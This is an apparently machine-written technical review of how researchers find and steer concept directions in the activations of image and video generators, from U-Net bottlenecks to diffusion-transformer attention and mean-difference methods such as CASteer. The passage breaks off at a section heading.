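# Finding and steering concept directions in image and video generators

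## How image and video generators work, and what a concept direction is

An image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture; a video generator produces a short clip instead. As it runs, the network computes many intermediate values, called activations, which researchers treat as vectors. Some directions in the space of these vectors, called concept directions, correspond to things people have words for, such as the age of a face, the style of a painting or the way a ball rolls. Steering means adding a vector in such a direction during this computation, which may make the face older or the ball roll the other way. It doesn't change the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. People use steering both to control generators and to find out how they work, and the two uses need different evidence. A slider that makes faces older is useful whatever the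 reason it works, but its success isn't enough to show how the network represents age.

### From noise to image

Most of the generators covered here are diffusion models. Training mixes random noise into real images, and the network learns to estimate the noise. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise that the network estimates.

Doing this on pixels is slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, therefore compressed the images first and ran the diffusion in the compressed space. An encoder network shrinks the image to a small grid with several numbers in each cell, called the latent. In FLUX.1, an image model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024 and that turns up often in this literature, height and width shrink by a factor of 8 and each cell holds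 16 numbers. A 512 × 512 picture becomes a 64 × 64 grid, with about a twelfth as many numbers as the original. (The company published no technical account of the architecture. These details come from Greenberg (2025), who worked them out from the source code in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*.)

Next comes the noise. Newer models mostly follow the recipe called rectified flow, which Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, scaled up for text-to-image work. It mixes a clean latent x with random noise ε along a straight line:

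z_t = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

The latent z_t is clean at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. The network takes z_t and t as input and learns to output the velocity ε − x, which points from the clean latent x towards the noise ε. Rombach and colleagues trained their network to output ε itself, and the rest of the procedure is much the same.

Generation follows the line backwards. It starts at t = 1 with random numbers, and each denoising step moves the latent a short way against the predicted velocity, so z at time t − Δ equals z_t − Δ·velocity. For example, suppose one number in the latent has clean value 2 and noise −1. Halfway along, z is 0.5 and the true velocity is −3, so one step of length 0.5 gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, the clean value. In practice, many clean images could have produced the same noisy latent, and the best the network can do is predict an average over them. The program therefore takes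 a small step, runs the network again on the slightly cleaner latent, and repeats. Rombach and colleagues gave 25 to 1,000 steps as the usual range for models at the time. At the end, a decoder network turns the finished latent into pixels in one pass.

A diffusion model runs the same network, with the same weights, at every denoising step. An activation is therefore identified by its layer, its position in the image and its denoising step, and anyone steering the model has to choose all three.

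### Prompts, guidance and fewer steps

The prompt enters the generator through text encoders, which are separate networks that turn words into vectors. FLUX.1 has two text encoders. T5 produces a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and CLIP produces one vector for the whole prompt.

Left to itself a diffusion model follows its prompt rather loosely, and most systems strengthen the prompt's pull with classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), who introduced the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, dropped the condition (a class label in their experiments) at random during training, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At each denoising step they ran the network both ways and combined the results:

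guided prediction = (1 + w)·(prediction with condition) − w·(prediction without it)

With w = 0, this is the ordinary conditional prediction. Larger values of w exaggerate the condition's effect on the prediction, which improves individual images but makes the set of images less varied.

Guidance resembles steering in that it also moves along a difference between two vectors, but it changes the network's output rather than its internal activations. It can still change the effect of steering. Suppose an added vector shifts the network's prediction by δ. If the researcher adds it in both the run with the prompt and the run without it, the guided prediction also shifts by δ. If the researcher adds it only in the run with the prompt, the shift is (1 + w)·δ, which is five times as large for w = 4. Two experiments that report the same steering strength can therefore differ in effect by a factor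 of 1 + w. Some models avoid this issue. FLUX.1-dev was trained to take the guidance strength as an input and, as *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (2025) points out, has no explicit run without the prompt.

Distillation trains a student model to produce in a few steps what its teacher produces in many. The training often uses a discriminator, another network that compares the student's outputs with real images or with the teacher's outputs. *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023) reduced the number of steps to between one and four for the Stable Diffusion family. In the user studies of *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2024), a distilled version of Stable Diffusion 3 matched its teacher's image quality in 4 steps instead of 50, but followed prompts slightly less well. Video generators also need fewer steps now, and the survey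 *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) includes one that needs a single step.

FLUX.1-schnell, a four-step model, is popular for interpretability work because it needs little compute. Papers disagree about which model was its teacher. *NanoFLUX* (2026) names FLUX.1-dev, while *pi-Flow* (2025) names the closed model FLUX.1-pro, so a direction found in dev may not exist in schnell. *pi-Flow* also reports that schnell often draws missing, extra or distorted limbs even without steering. A study that counts mangled hands as a side effect of steering therefore needs to compare the steered images with unsteered ones.

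### The networks

Three designs come up repeatedly. The oldest is the U-Net, which early versions of Stable Diffusion used. Its layers shrink the latent through several resolutions down to a narrow middle, called the bottleneck or h-space, and then expand it again. Text enters by cross-attention at several of these resolutions. Attention compares each position's query with the keys of other positions and gives that position an average of their values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. In the U-Net's cross-attention, the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the text. Information flows only from the text to the image, so the U-Net never changes the text vectors.

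*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) introduced the diffusion transformer, or DiT, which drops the U-Net's changes of resolution. It cuts the latent into small patches and treats each patch as a token, much as a language model treats words. Adaptive normalisation rescales and shifts the activations according to the denoising step and a class label. The original DiT took no text prompt. Esser and colleagues added one with the MM-DiT, in which text tokens and image tokens have separate weights but share the attention operation, so information passes between them in both directions. The text vectors therefore also change from layer to layer, which gives a researcher a second place to intervene. According to *TIDE* (2026), most leading text-to-image diffusion models now have this form.

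*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces the internal computations of FLUX.1, which has 19 "double-stream" blocks with separate weights for text and image, followed by 38 "single-stream" blocks that process both together. At 512 × 512 pixels, the model uses 1,024 image tokens and 512 text tokens, each represented by a vector of 3,072 numbers.

The remaining design, the autoregressive model, generates an image without denoising. It produces one discrete token at a time, each conditional on everything before it, as a language model does with text. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) studies three such models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which each produce text and images with the same weights. UniAR's image tokens come from a vision encoder that had already been trained to align with language, whereas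 those of Emu3.5 and Liquid serve to reconstruct pixels. Steering here means adding the vector at each token as the model generates it.

For video, the grid also has a time dimension. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) examines diffusion transformers whose encoder compresses the first frame by itself and each later group of four frames together. The encoder also shrinks height and width by the usual factor of eight. A clip of 81 frames becomes 21 latent frames, which the model cuts into patches that span time as well as space. Attention runs over the whole clip, so a token from the first second can use information from the last. At 512 × 512 pixels, with patches one latent frame deep and two cells wide and high, the clip becomes 21,504 tokens, compared with 1,024 for a still image.

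### Activations and directions

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token or image position. In transformers, researchers usually look for it in the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described for language models. Each attention or feed-forward layer reads a token's current vector, computes an update and adds it back. Mazur and colleagues make use of the same structure in FLUX.1, where the vector at some depth, at any given denoising step, is the sum of the initial embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. This makes steering natural, because a vector added by a researcher joins the same sum and every later layer can read it.

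A concept direction is a vector v in this space along which one concept becomes stronger or weaker. The basic steering update is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation, h′ the changed activation and α the steering strength. Negative α pushes the other way. Researchers often scale v to length 1 so that α alone sets the distance.

Suppose h has two numbers instead of 3,072, with h = (3, 1), and the direction for age is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The amount of "age" in h is the dot product of h and v, 0.6·3 + 0.8·1 = 2.6. Steering with α = 5 gives h′ = h + 5v = (6, 5), which raises the dot product with v by 5, to 7.6. Dot products with directions at right angles to v don't change. But if the model represents glasses along (1, 0), steering toward age also raises the amount of "glasses" from 3 to 6, because the two directions have a dot product of 0.6 and 5·0.6 = 3.

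The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and whether it is true is an open question. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak version, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong one, in which all or nearly all are. Steering a concept requires only that this particular concept be approximately a direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they count as the same. The best direction for reading a concept also need not be the best one for changing it. Park and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *From Weights to Activations* (2026), use two formal definitions of linear representation. One concerns the model's output words and connects to probing,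 the other concerns the input context and connects to steering, and unifying them requires a specially chosen inner product.

Even if the hypothesis is true, a direction can mix several concepts. Models seem to pack more features into a space than it has dimensions, which forces some features to overlap, as age and glasses do. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) adds that a direction computed from a limited set of examples can pick up other features that happened to vary among them. If most of the old faces in the examples wear glasses, the "age" vector will also partly represent glasses.

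Some concepts may not be lines. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found days of the week arranged in a circle in two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found that the models used the circle for sums such as "two days after Monday". *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes this picture. It swaps the weekday at the end of a text while keeping the preceding words the same, to separate movement around the ring from shifts caused by the context. Hue is also circular, so it might raise the same difficulty in an image generator. But all this evidence comes from language models, and researchers have to test the hypothesis for images and video one concept at a time.

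### Readable, effective, used

People who find a concept direction tend to treat three different claims as one: that the concept can be read from the activations, that pushing the activations along the direction changes the output, and that the model uses the direction when it runs without intervention.

The usual tool for reading is a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from activations. A probe that succeeds on new examples shows a correlation, but a probe that fails does not show that the information is absent. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, trained probes to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones. The probes reached about 81% accuracy on activations inside the video model Wan but stayed at chance on the encoder's latent. The team concluded that the diffusion model constructs the signal. *Probing Physics in Motion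 Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) confirmed that linear readouts of the latent fail, but reached 62% after applying one fixed nonlinear transform. So at least part of the information was already in the latent, in a form a linear probe cannot read.

Pushing activations along a direction is an intervention, so a change that follows is causal evidence. Kneifl and colleagues took random seeds for which a video model made a ball roll left, pushed the activations along the "right" direction, and saw balls roll right. Pushing along the "left" direction reversed none of them, as expected if the effect depends on the direction and not just on disturbing the activations. They treat this as a test of whether the model uses the representation, but it is only a partial test. It shows that later layers respond to the direction when the push is hard enough, and a hard push can take activations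 to values they never reach in ordinary generation.

To show that a model uses v, researchers would need evidence that an ordinary prompt for "an old man" moves activations along v, and that the wrinkles fade when they remove only that movement. Such experiments need careful controls and are rarer. How well a probe can read a property from the activations is weak evidence that the model uses it there. Esmati and colleagues found physical plausibility easiest to read at block 22 of the 30 in their Wan model, but noise damaged plausibility most when they injected it around blocks 3 to 5. This comparison still doesn't establish what the model uses, because random noise disturbs everything in a block and because a probe scored the results. The team calls its results correlational, with partial causal evidence.

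A direction can pass the tests for reading and pushing and still have the wrong name. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a vector from correct and incorrect answers in a language model and steered with it. With the same sign throughout, the vector pushed towards the answer the model already favoured, even when that answer was wrong. It therefore behaved like a direction for the model's likely answer rather than for correctness. An "age" vector in an image generator could be misnamed in a similar way. For instance, it could track how typical a portrait is of the training data and still produce a row of convincingly older faces.

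## Choosing where in the model to intervene

To steer a generator, a researcher first has to choose where to intervene. The main candidates are the bottleneck of a U-Net, the text vectors that enter the generator, the cross-attention layers where text meets image and, in diffusion transformers, the attention heads and the residual stream. Most papers show that steering works at one place, but not that it works better there than elsewhere. Only a few experiments compare several places using the same method.

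### The U-Net bottleneck

In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) found the first editable directions in the bottleneck, or h-space, of U-Nets trained on narrow collections of pictures, such as faces, dogs or churches. In their face model, the bottleneck is an 8 × 8 grid with 512 numbers in each cell, a sixth as many numbers as in the 256 × 256 picture.

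Their first obstacle was the sampling procedure. In these models a noisy image is z = √s·x + √(1 − s)·ε, where x is the clean image, ε is noise and s is the share of signal, which grows towards 1 during generation. At each denoising step, the sampler uses the network's noise estimate n twice. It removes the noise to get a guess P at the clean image, then mixes a little less of the same noise back in:

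P = (z − √(1 − s)·n) / √s

next z = √s′·P + √(1 − s′)·n

Here s′ is the slightly larger share of signal at the next step. Suppose s = 0.495 and s′ = 0.5, and an edit changes n by δ. The first term of the next z changes by −0.714δ and the second by +0.707δ, leaving only −0.007δ. Kwon and colleagues concluded that the edit cancels itself out. Their remedy, the asymmetric reverse process (Asyrp), uses the edited estimate in P and the original one in the second term, so the full −0.714δ remains. It requires two runs of the network per step instead of one.

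The cancellation argument does not show that editing both terms is ineffective. The sampler multiplies the network's entire estimate n by the same −0.007, and over many steps this is enough to turn noise into a face. An edit that pushes the same way at every step can also add up. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, 2023) edited both terms and still changed the pictures. The asymmetric update made their edits stronger, but they got very similar results without it by rescaling the direction. A steering strength tuned for one update is therefore wrong for the other, which matters because recent methods such as *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) use the asymmetric one.

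Kwon and colleagues found the edits by training a small network to output an offset for the bottleneck. They used CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to train the network to change pictures in a way that matched the change from "face" to "smiling face". The network could output a different offset for every picture and every step, but averaging the offsets over 20 pictures, and then over the steps as well, gave new faces almost the same smile. This is good evidence that smiling is roughly one direction in this space. Larger offsets made bigger smiles, negative offsets had the opposite effect even though they weren't used in training, and offsets for different attributes could be added together. Random offsets of the same size changed little. The averages were less reliable for edits that took a face outside the training data, such as turning it into a Pixar character.

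Kwon and colleagues also tried the same training at other layers. The six earliest layers produced hardly any visible change. The layers on either side of the bottleneck worked but were hard to tune, and later layers produced severe artefacts. These results support choosing the bottleneck, though the team judged them by eye on training pictures. The edits changed the main object but seldom the overall style or anything peripheral.

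Haas and colleagues tested more directly what the bottleneck controls. They generated two faces and swapped their bottleneck activations at every step, keeping the sampling noise unchanged. This swapped high-level properties such as gender but left the backgrounds in place. A U-Net also has skip connections, which carry activations from early layers straight to late ones, and information about the background presumably passes through these instead of the bottleneck.

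The same team also found directions without text. They ran principal component analysis on the bottleneck activations of many generated faces to find the directions along which those activations vary most. Several of the leading components changed pose, gender, age or smile. Random directions of the same length made only minor changes, and degraded the picture at larger strengths.

Principal components mostly changed the whole face. To find smaller changes, Haas and colleagues used the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the network's noise estimate responds to small changes in the bottleneck. Its leading singular vectors are the bottleneck directions that change the estimate most for a given picture. Some of these directions closed the eyes or raised the eyebrows, and they had similar effects on other faces.

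Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, used a different Jacobian, J, from the noisy image to the bottleneck. They looked for the unit vector v that maximizes the length of Jv. This is the direction in which a small change to the noisy image moves the bottleneck most. Then they looked for the next such vector at right angles to the first, and so on. To edit a picture, they moved the noisy image at a single step and did not edit the bottleneck directly. The results included changes of age, species and facial expression. When they computed the Jacobian with the prompt "lion", all the leading directions added lion-like features.

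These edits show that a direction chosen for its effect on the bottleneck can change the picture in a recognisable way. The change may not pass through the bottleneck, however, because the altered image also feeds the skip connections. To reuse a direction on a second picture, Park and colleagues mapped it into h-space, projected it onto the directions available to the second picture and mapped it back. This worked at the start of generation but much less well later, when the directions available to different pictures had become less alike.

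Jacobian and principal components are unlabeled, so a person has to look at the edited pictures and decide what each direction does. This is easier for faces than for most things. When Haas and colleagues repeated their work on models that generate churches and bedrooms, the directions were harder to interpret.

The directions also mix attributes. Haas and colleagues computed a "glasses" direction from labelled examples, added it, and scored the results with CLIP. The score for glasses changed by 0.32, but age changed by 0.68 and gender by 0.66. After they subtracted the direction's overlap with the directions for other attributes, glasses changed by 0.38, age by 0.13 and gender by 0.07. However, the effect on hats grew from 0.14 to 0.36. Park and colleagues found that a beard direction turned a woman into a man, and attributed this to the training data, where few women have beards.

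These experiments all used small specialised models, except for some of Park and colleagues' edits in Stable Diffusion, which sometimes changed the picture abruptly. *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) added learned gender vectors to Stable Diffusion's bottleneck, and the pictures changed gradually. Changing only one attribute was difficult, so the method averages the steered and unsteered latents to stay close to the original picture. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) found that pictures by different artists form separate clusters in h-space at every noise level tested. The bottleneck therefore contains information about style, even though Kwon and colleagues' edits seldom changed a picture's style.

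### The text vectors

A researcher can also change the text vectors before the generator receives them, and run the generator as usual. The text encoder runs once per picture, so one change lasts for the whole generation. Each vector belongs to a token, so the change can target one word in the prompt. *SAEdit* (2025) finds directions in the T5 encoder's vectors by comparing pairs of prompts with and without an attribute, using a sparse autoencoder to separate the attribute from the rest.

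*Attribute Token Arithmetic* (2026) does something similar for visual autoregressive models. From a single picture, it learns one direction for a general concept and one for a specific concept, and adds each at the matching word of the prompt. The difference between the two directions is the attribute. This method made a cake gradually more apple-shaped and gave a sheep the look of a hairless Sphynx cat.

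The generator is trained to follow its text vectors, so changing them changes the picture, as expected. This makes them convenient for controlling the output, but editing them reveals little about how the image network represents the edited attribute.

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used activation patching to compare components of the text encoder and the U-Net. They added noise to the relevant words of the prompt so that the picture lost an attribute, then restored the original activation at one component to see whether the attribute came back. In Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder, it came back only when they restored the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. In the U-Net, different attributes depended on different sets of components spread through the network.

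The procedure that suggested intervening in the text encoder does not work on every model. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), Basu and colleagues found that it failed to pinpoint a location in newer models such as SDXL.

### Cross-attention

The 2024 study therefore used a different intervention, feeding an altered prompt to a few neighbouring cross-attention layers in the U-Net and the original prompt to all the others. If removing an artist's name from the prompt at those layers removes the artist's style from the picture, the style information must enter there. Changing the prompt at a small fraction of the layers was enough to control style, objects or facts. This locates where the U-Net takes in information from the text, though later layers may turn that information into brushstrokes.

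Cross-attention was already popular for editing. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes two such methods. Prompt-to-Prompt changes attention patterns to alter a picture's content without retraining the model, and Attend-and-Excite strengthens attention to words that the picture would otherwise leave out. Both methods change which words influence each part of the image, rather than adding a concept direction.

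*Attention Frequency Modulation* (2026) adjusts the matching scores between words and image positions to favour spatially coarser or finer attention patterns. It found that these patterns start coarse and become finer as denoising proceeds. The method acts on the first half of the U-Net, where this progression was most stable across prompts and random seeds. That stability makes the effect easier to measure, but it doesn't show that these layers influence the picture most. The paper doesn't claim that its adjustment separates layout from detail in the finished image.

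Another reason to consider intervening on attention is that it can be used to map where a concept appears in an image. ConceptAttention (Helbling et al., 2025), a method for diffusion transformers, produces a heat map for any chosen word. It adds a token for each word that can read from the image tokens, but the image tokens can't read from it. The method then compares the word's attention output with that of each image patch to make the map. The maps are sharp enough to outline objects. But because the added tokens can't affect the image, the method on its own can only show where a concept appears, not which activations put it there.

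Heavy attention to a token doesn't prove that the attention shapes the picture, either. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* suppressed the tokens that received the most attention, and the pictures still matched their prompts about as well as before, according to the usual automatic scores. Strengthening attention to a token can still be a useful control, even if the model doesn't need that attention in ordinary generation.

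### Diffusion transformers

The bottleneck methods can't be applied directly to a diffusion transformer, because it has no bottleneck. At 512 × 512 pixels, FLUX.1's 1,024 image tokens hold about 3.1 million numbers at every depth, 48 times as many as the latent that enters the network. No layer compresses the picture, so the architecture alone doesn't show where to look. Park and colleagues also relied on straight-line distances being meaningful in h-space, and left open whether transformers have a similar space.

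An MM-DiT such as FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention layers to edit, because text and image share one attention operation. *QK-Edit* (2026) shows that methods designed for the U-Net's separate text and image attention can give poor results when applied directly to this joint operation.

*Dual-Channel Attention Guidance for Training-Free Image Editing Control in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes the keys in joint attention as a coarse, nonlinear control and the values as a fine, linear one. The values act linearly because attention averages them with weights that sum to 1, so adding αv to every value adds exactly αv to the output. Changing a key changes the weights, by an amount that depends on how well every other token matches the query.

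Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag (2025), in *FluxSpace*, intervene on the attention outputs of FLUX.1-dev. For the same image tokens, they compute the output of an attention layer three times: with the original prompt (call this vector a), with an edit prompt such as "eyeglasses" (e), and with an empty prompt (b). They remove from e the part that lies along b, since this should reflect the image rather than the edit, and add what remains:

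e′ = e − (e·b / ‖b‖²)·b

new output = a + λe′

The strength λ plays the same role as α. An attention-based mask restricts the edit to the patches that respond to the edit prompt. To change the overall style, the method also alters the single CLIP vector that rescales activations throughout the network. Changing this vector without the attention edit made a portrait look more like a comic book.

Dalva and colleagues compared their method with four others by adding eyeglasses or smiles to 60 images. For eyeglasses, their method's pictures stayed closest to the originals, with a CLIP image similarity of 0.942 against 0.935 for the next best method. But they matched the edit text less well than the best competitor's, at 0.318 against 0.372. Similarity to the original is an awkward measure of success, since an edit that does nothing gets a perfect score. Ratings from 50 people are more persuasive.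 They rated how well each picture showed the edit while keeping the person's features, and gave the method 4.19 out of 5, against 3.34 for the runner-up.

Changing these attention outputs can produce fairly selective edits. But the method computes e′ anew for each image, layer and denoising step, so e′ falls short of a concept direction in the h-space sense, where one averaged vector added a smile to many faces. Dalva and colleagues' ablations varied the strengths, the mask and the starting step but always edited attention, so they don't show that attention is a better place to intervene than other parts of the model.

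*Responsible Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) learns concept vectors and adds them to the attention heads of diffusion transformers (heads are attention operations that run in parallel within a layer). In U-Net models, it adds the vectors to the bottleneck instead. In experiments on SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt and FLUX, the vectors made the models' output fairer while preserving image quality. The heads also had a nearly linear structure similar to the bottleneck's, so this structure does not seem to depend on compressing the image through a narrow layer.

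The remaining candidate is the residual stream. Editing it is similar to editing an attention head, because the network multiplies the heads' outputs by a fixed matrix, rescales the result and adds it to the residual stream. Adding a vector to a head's output thus amounts to adding some other vector to the residual stream at the same depth. However, a change to one head's output can affect only a small part of the residual stream's space, which limits what the edit can disturb but may leave out part of the concept. A vector added directly to the residual stream can point in any direction, so it can capture a concept that several heads and feed-forward layers built together, but it can also disturb more.

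## Getting a direction from contrasting examples

Once a researcher has chosen where to intervene, the simplest way to get a direction is to compare activations from examples with and without the concept. The idea became familiar in the early 2010s through word vectors, where the offset from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the offset from "king" to "queen".

### Averaging the differences

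For an image generator, the procedure has five steps:

1. Write contrast pairs, which are prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a man in a park, smiling" and "a man in a park".
2. Run the generator on both prompts in each pair, starting from the same random noise.
3. Record the activations at the chosen layer and denoising step, and average them over the image to get one vector per run.
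4. In each pair, subtract the vector without the concept from the vector with it, then average these differences over all pairs.
5. Divide the result by its length.

Starting from the same noise keeps the two pictures similar in layout, so fewer accidental differences get into the subtraction.

For example, suppose we want to find the direction for smiling in a model whose activations each have three numbers. A smile adds (2, 0, 0) to the activation, glasses add (0, 1, 0) and bright light adds (1, 0, 1).

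| | Smiling | Not smiling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Pair 2 | (3, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Average | (2.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | (2, 0.5, 0) |

Both pictures in pair 2 have bright light, so the light cancels. Pair 1 is badly matched because only the smiling person wears glasses, and half of that difference remains after averaging. Dividing the average difference by its length gives about (0.97, 0.24, 0). Steering with α = 5 then adds 4.85 to the first number and 1.2 to the second. That 1.2 is more than the full difference between wearing no glasses and wearing them.

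Adding more pairs reduces the effect of accidental mismatches but not systematic ones. If every smiling person wears glasses, a thousand pairs still give (2, 1, 0). In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) found that pairs like "a young woman" and "an old man" produced a direction that changed gender along with age. They got a cleaner direction by writing "person" in both prompts and averaging only over the tokens for "young" and "old".

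Another remedy is to balance the pairs. In the example, we could add a third pair in which the person who isn't smiling wears the glasses, with activations (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Its difference is (2, −1, 0), and the average over all three pairs is (2, 0, 0).

If new pairs aren't available, projection can remove the leak. The researcher finds a direction u for glasses from other examples, scales it to length 1, and subtracts the part of v that lies along it:

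v − (v·u)u = (2, 0.5, 0) − 0.5·(0, 1, 0) = (2, 0, 0)

This works because smiling and glasses are at right angles in this model. Smiling and bright light are not at right angles, so projecting the light direction out of (2, 0, 0) gives (1, 0, −1), which adds one smile and removes one unit of light. This direction would darken the picture, although the projection was meant to leave the light unchanged. A similar side effect may explain why Haas and colleagues' glasses direction affected hats more after they projected out other attributes.

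### Mean difference or probe

A researcher can also train a linear probe on the same activations and use its weights as the direction. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) and its extended version, *InterFaceGAN* (2020), did this for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn one random vector into a picture in a single pass. They trained a support vector machine, a kind of linear classifier, for each of five attributes (pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses). Each classifier finds a flat boundary between the vectors of faces with and without the attribute, and moving a face's vector at right angles to this boundary edits that attribute. The classifiers were over 95% accurate on clear-cut cases and over 75% accurate on 480,000 other faces.

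In the smile example, however, a probe fitted by least squares to the labels 1 (smiling) and 0 (not smiling) gets the weights (0.5, 0, −0.5) and predicts every label perfectly. It gives glasses no weight, and it subtracts the third number to cancel the effect of light on the first, so it detects smiles better than the mean difference does. But its weights point along (1, 0, −1), so steering with them darkens the picture. A support vector machine trained on the same four activations gives (2, 1, −1), which also adds glasses.

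The mean difference and the least-squares probe give the same direction when, apart from the concept, activations vary equally in all directions. The two directions differ when other properties make some of the activation values rise and fall together, as light does here.

Theory suggests using both. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, start from a method called LEACE, which finds the smallest change to the activations that leaves a linear probe nothing to predict the concept from. For a single yes-or-no concept, its formula can be written as

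h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·d)]·d

where μ is the average activation, w the probe's weights and d the mean difference. The probe measures how much of the concept is present, and the activation moves along the mean difference. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the usual shortcut, subtracting the part of h that lies along d, is optimal when the activations are standardised, meaning that they average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Otherwise the shortcut can remove too much or too little.

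Probe weights can still steer a generator. *Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* added them to the activations of a music generator to control instruments, vocals and genre, with the strongest effects at early layers. The main measure of success was the probe's own output, which is weak evidence because adding a probe's weights to the activations raises its output by construction. Tests with a separate audio-language model did confirm that the method could suppress a concept.

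A probe's label can also be a poor guide to what its direction does. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the text tokens of MM-DiTs to detect when a requested object was missing from the picture. Strengthening this "omission signal" made missing objects appear, the opposite of what one would expect from the label alone. Perhaps later layers respond to the signal by adding what is missing, but a probe can't establish that.

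### Removing concepts with CASteer

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) uses mean differences to remove concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and the diffusion transformer Sana. It steers the outputs of the cross-attention layers, using a separate vector for each layer and denoising step. To remove Snoopy, it uses 50 prompt pairs, such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird). To remove nudity, it uses 210 pairs, made by combining 15 descriptions of people with 14 settings.

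During generation, the method changes the output h at each image patch according to how much of the concept it contains:

h′ = h − β(h·s)s

where s is the direction, scaled to length 1. An optional rule, called clipping, leaves a patch alone if h·s is negative. Setting β = 1 removes everything along s. The team uses β = 2, which reverses it, so that a patch with h·s = 3 ends up with −3. Their reason is that a reversal keeps the length of h unchanged. But *MidSteer*, which has the same first author, treats this reversal as a way to switch a concept to its opposite, and a linear probe could still read the concept from the reversed activations.

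The team tested nudity removal on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A detector found 646 exposed body parts, including bellies, feet and armpits, in Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures. With steering and clipping, the detector found 7, compared with 18 for the next best method.

Broader concepts were harder to remove. *CASteer* averaged the vectors for hate, violence, self-harm and other categories, and the share of inappropriate pictures fell only from 48.9% to 25.6%. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that a single direction can't represent such varied concepts, so it clusters the differences between contrasting pictures to get several directions. The *CASteer* result is consistent with this argument, but averaging many vectors also weakens each one, which could also explain the result.

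Removing Snoopy also affected other pictures. The table compares *CASteer* with two methods that train the model to forget a concept (DoCo and SPM) and one that filters the text vectors (SAFREE). The CLIP scores measure how well pictures match the character's name. The last two columns show how much pictures of Mickey Mouse and of legislators changed from the originals (lower is better).

| | Snoopy score | Mickey score | Change in Mickey | Change in legislators |
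|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 78.5 | 74.7 | – | – |
| *CASteer*, with clipping | 48.5 | 70.4 | 89.6 | 37.1 |
| DoCo | 49.1 | 74.4 | 31.1 | 5.6 |
| SPM | 60.9 | 74.4 | 22.1 | 5.5 |
| SAFREE | 54.7 | 68.1 | 72.8 | 55.4 |

DoCo removed Snoopy almost as well as *CASteer* and changed the other pictures far less, which weakens the team's claim that *CASteer* leaves unrelated content intact. *CASteer*'s advantage is that it works when the prompt only hints at the concept. Models trained with DoCo or SPM to remove Mickey still drew him when given the prompt "a mouse from Disneyland". In a user study with prompts of this kind, people said *CASteer* had removed more of Mickey than SPM in 84% of comparisons, and that SPM had removed more in 2%.

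These experiments come close to showing that the model uses the direction in ordinary generation. At one layer of SDXL, h·s was high at the patches that became Snoopy and low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu or a dog. Reversing that component (β = 2) made Snoopy disappear. However, reversal does more than undo the prompt's effect, and smaller values of β suppressed concepts less. Setting β = 1 removes the component along s at the steered layers, so whatever remains of the concept must reach the picture some other way. The direction therefore seems to carry much of the concept but not all of it.

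For SDXL, the team computed the vectors in a single denoising step of its distilled version, SDXL-Turbo, and reused them at all 30 steps of the full model. Detections of exposed body parts still fell from 282 to 26. One direction per layer was therefore enough for this concept, and distillation had largely preserved those directions. Without clipping, the change is a fixed matrix multiplication that can be merged into the model's weights, so it adds no computation during generation.

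### Layers and denoising steps

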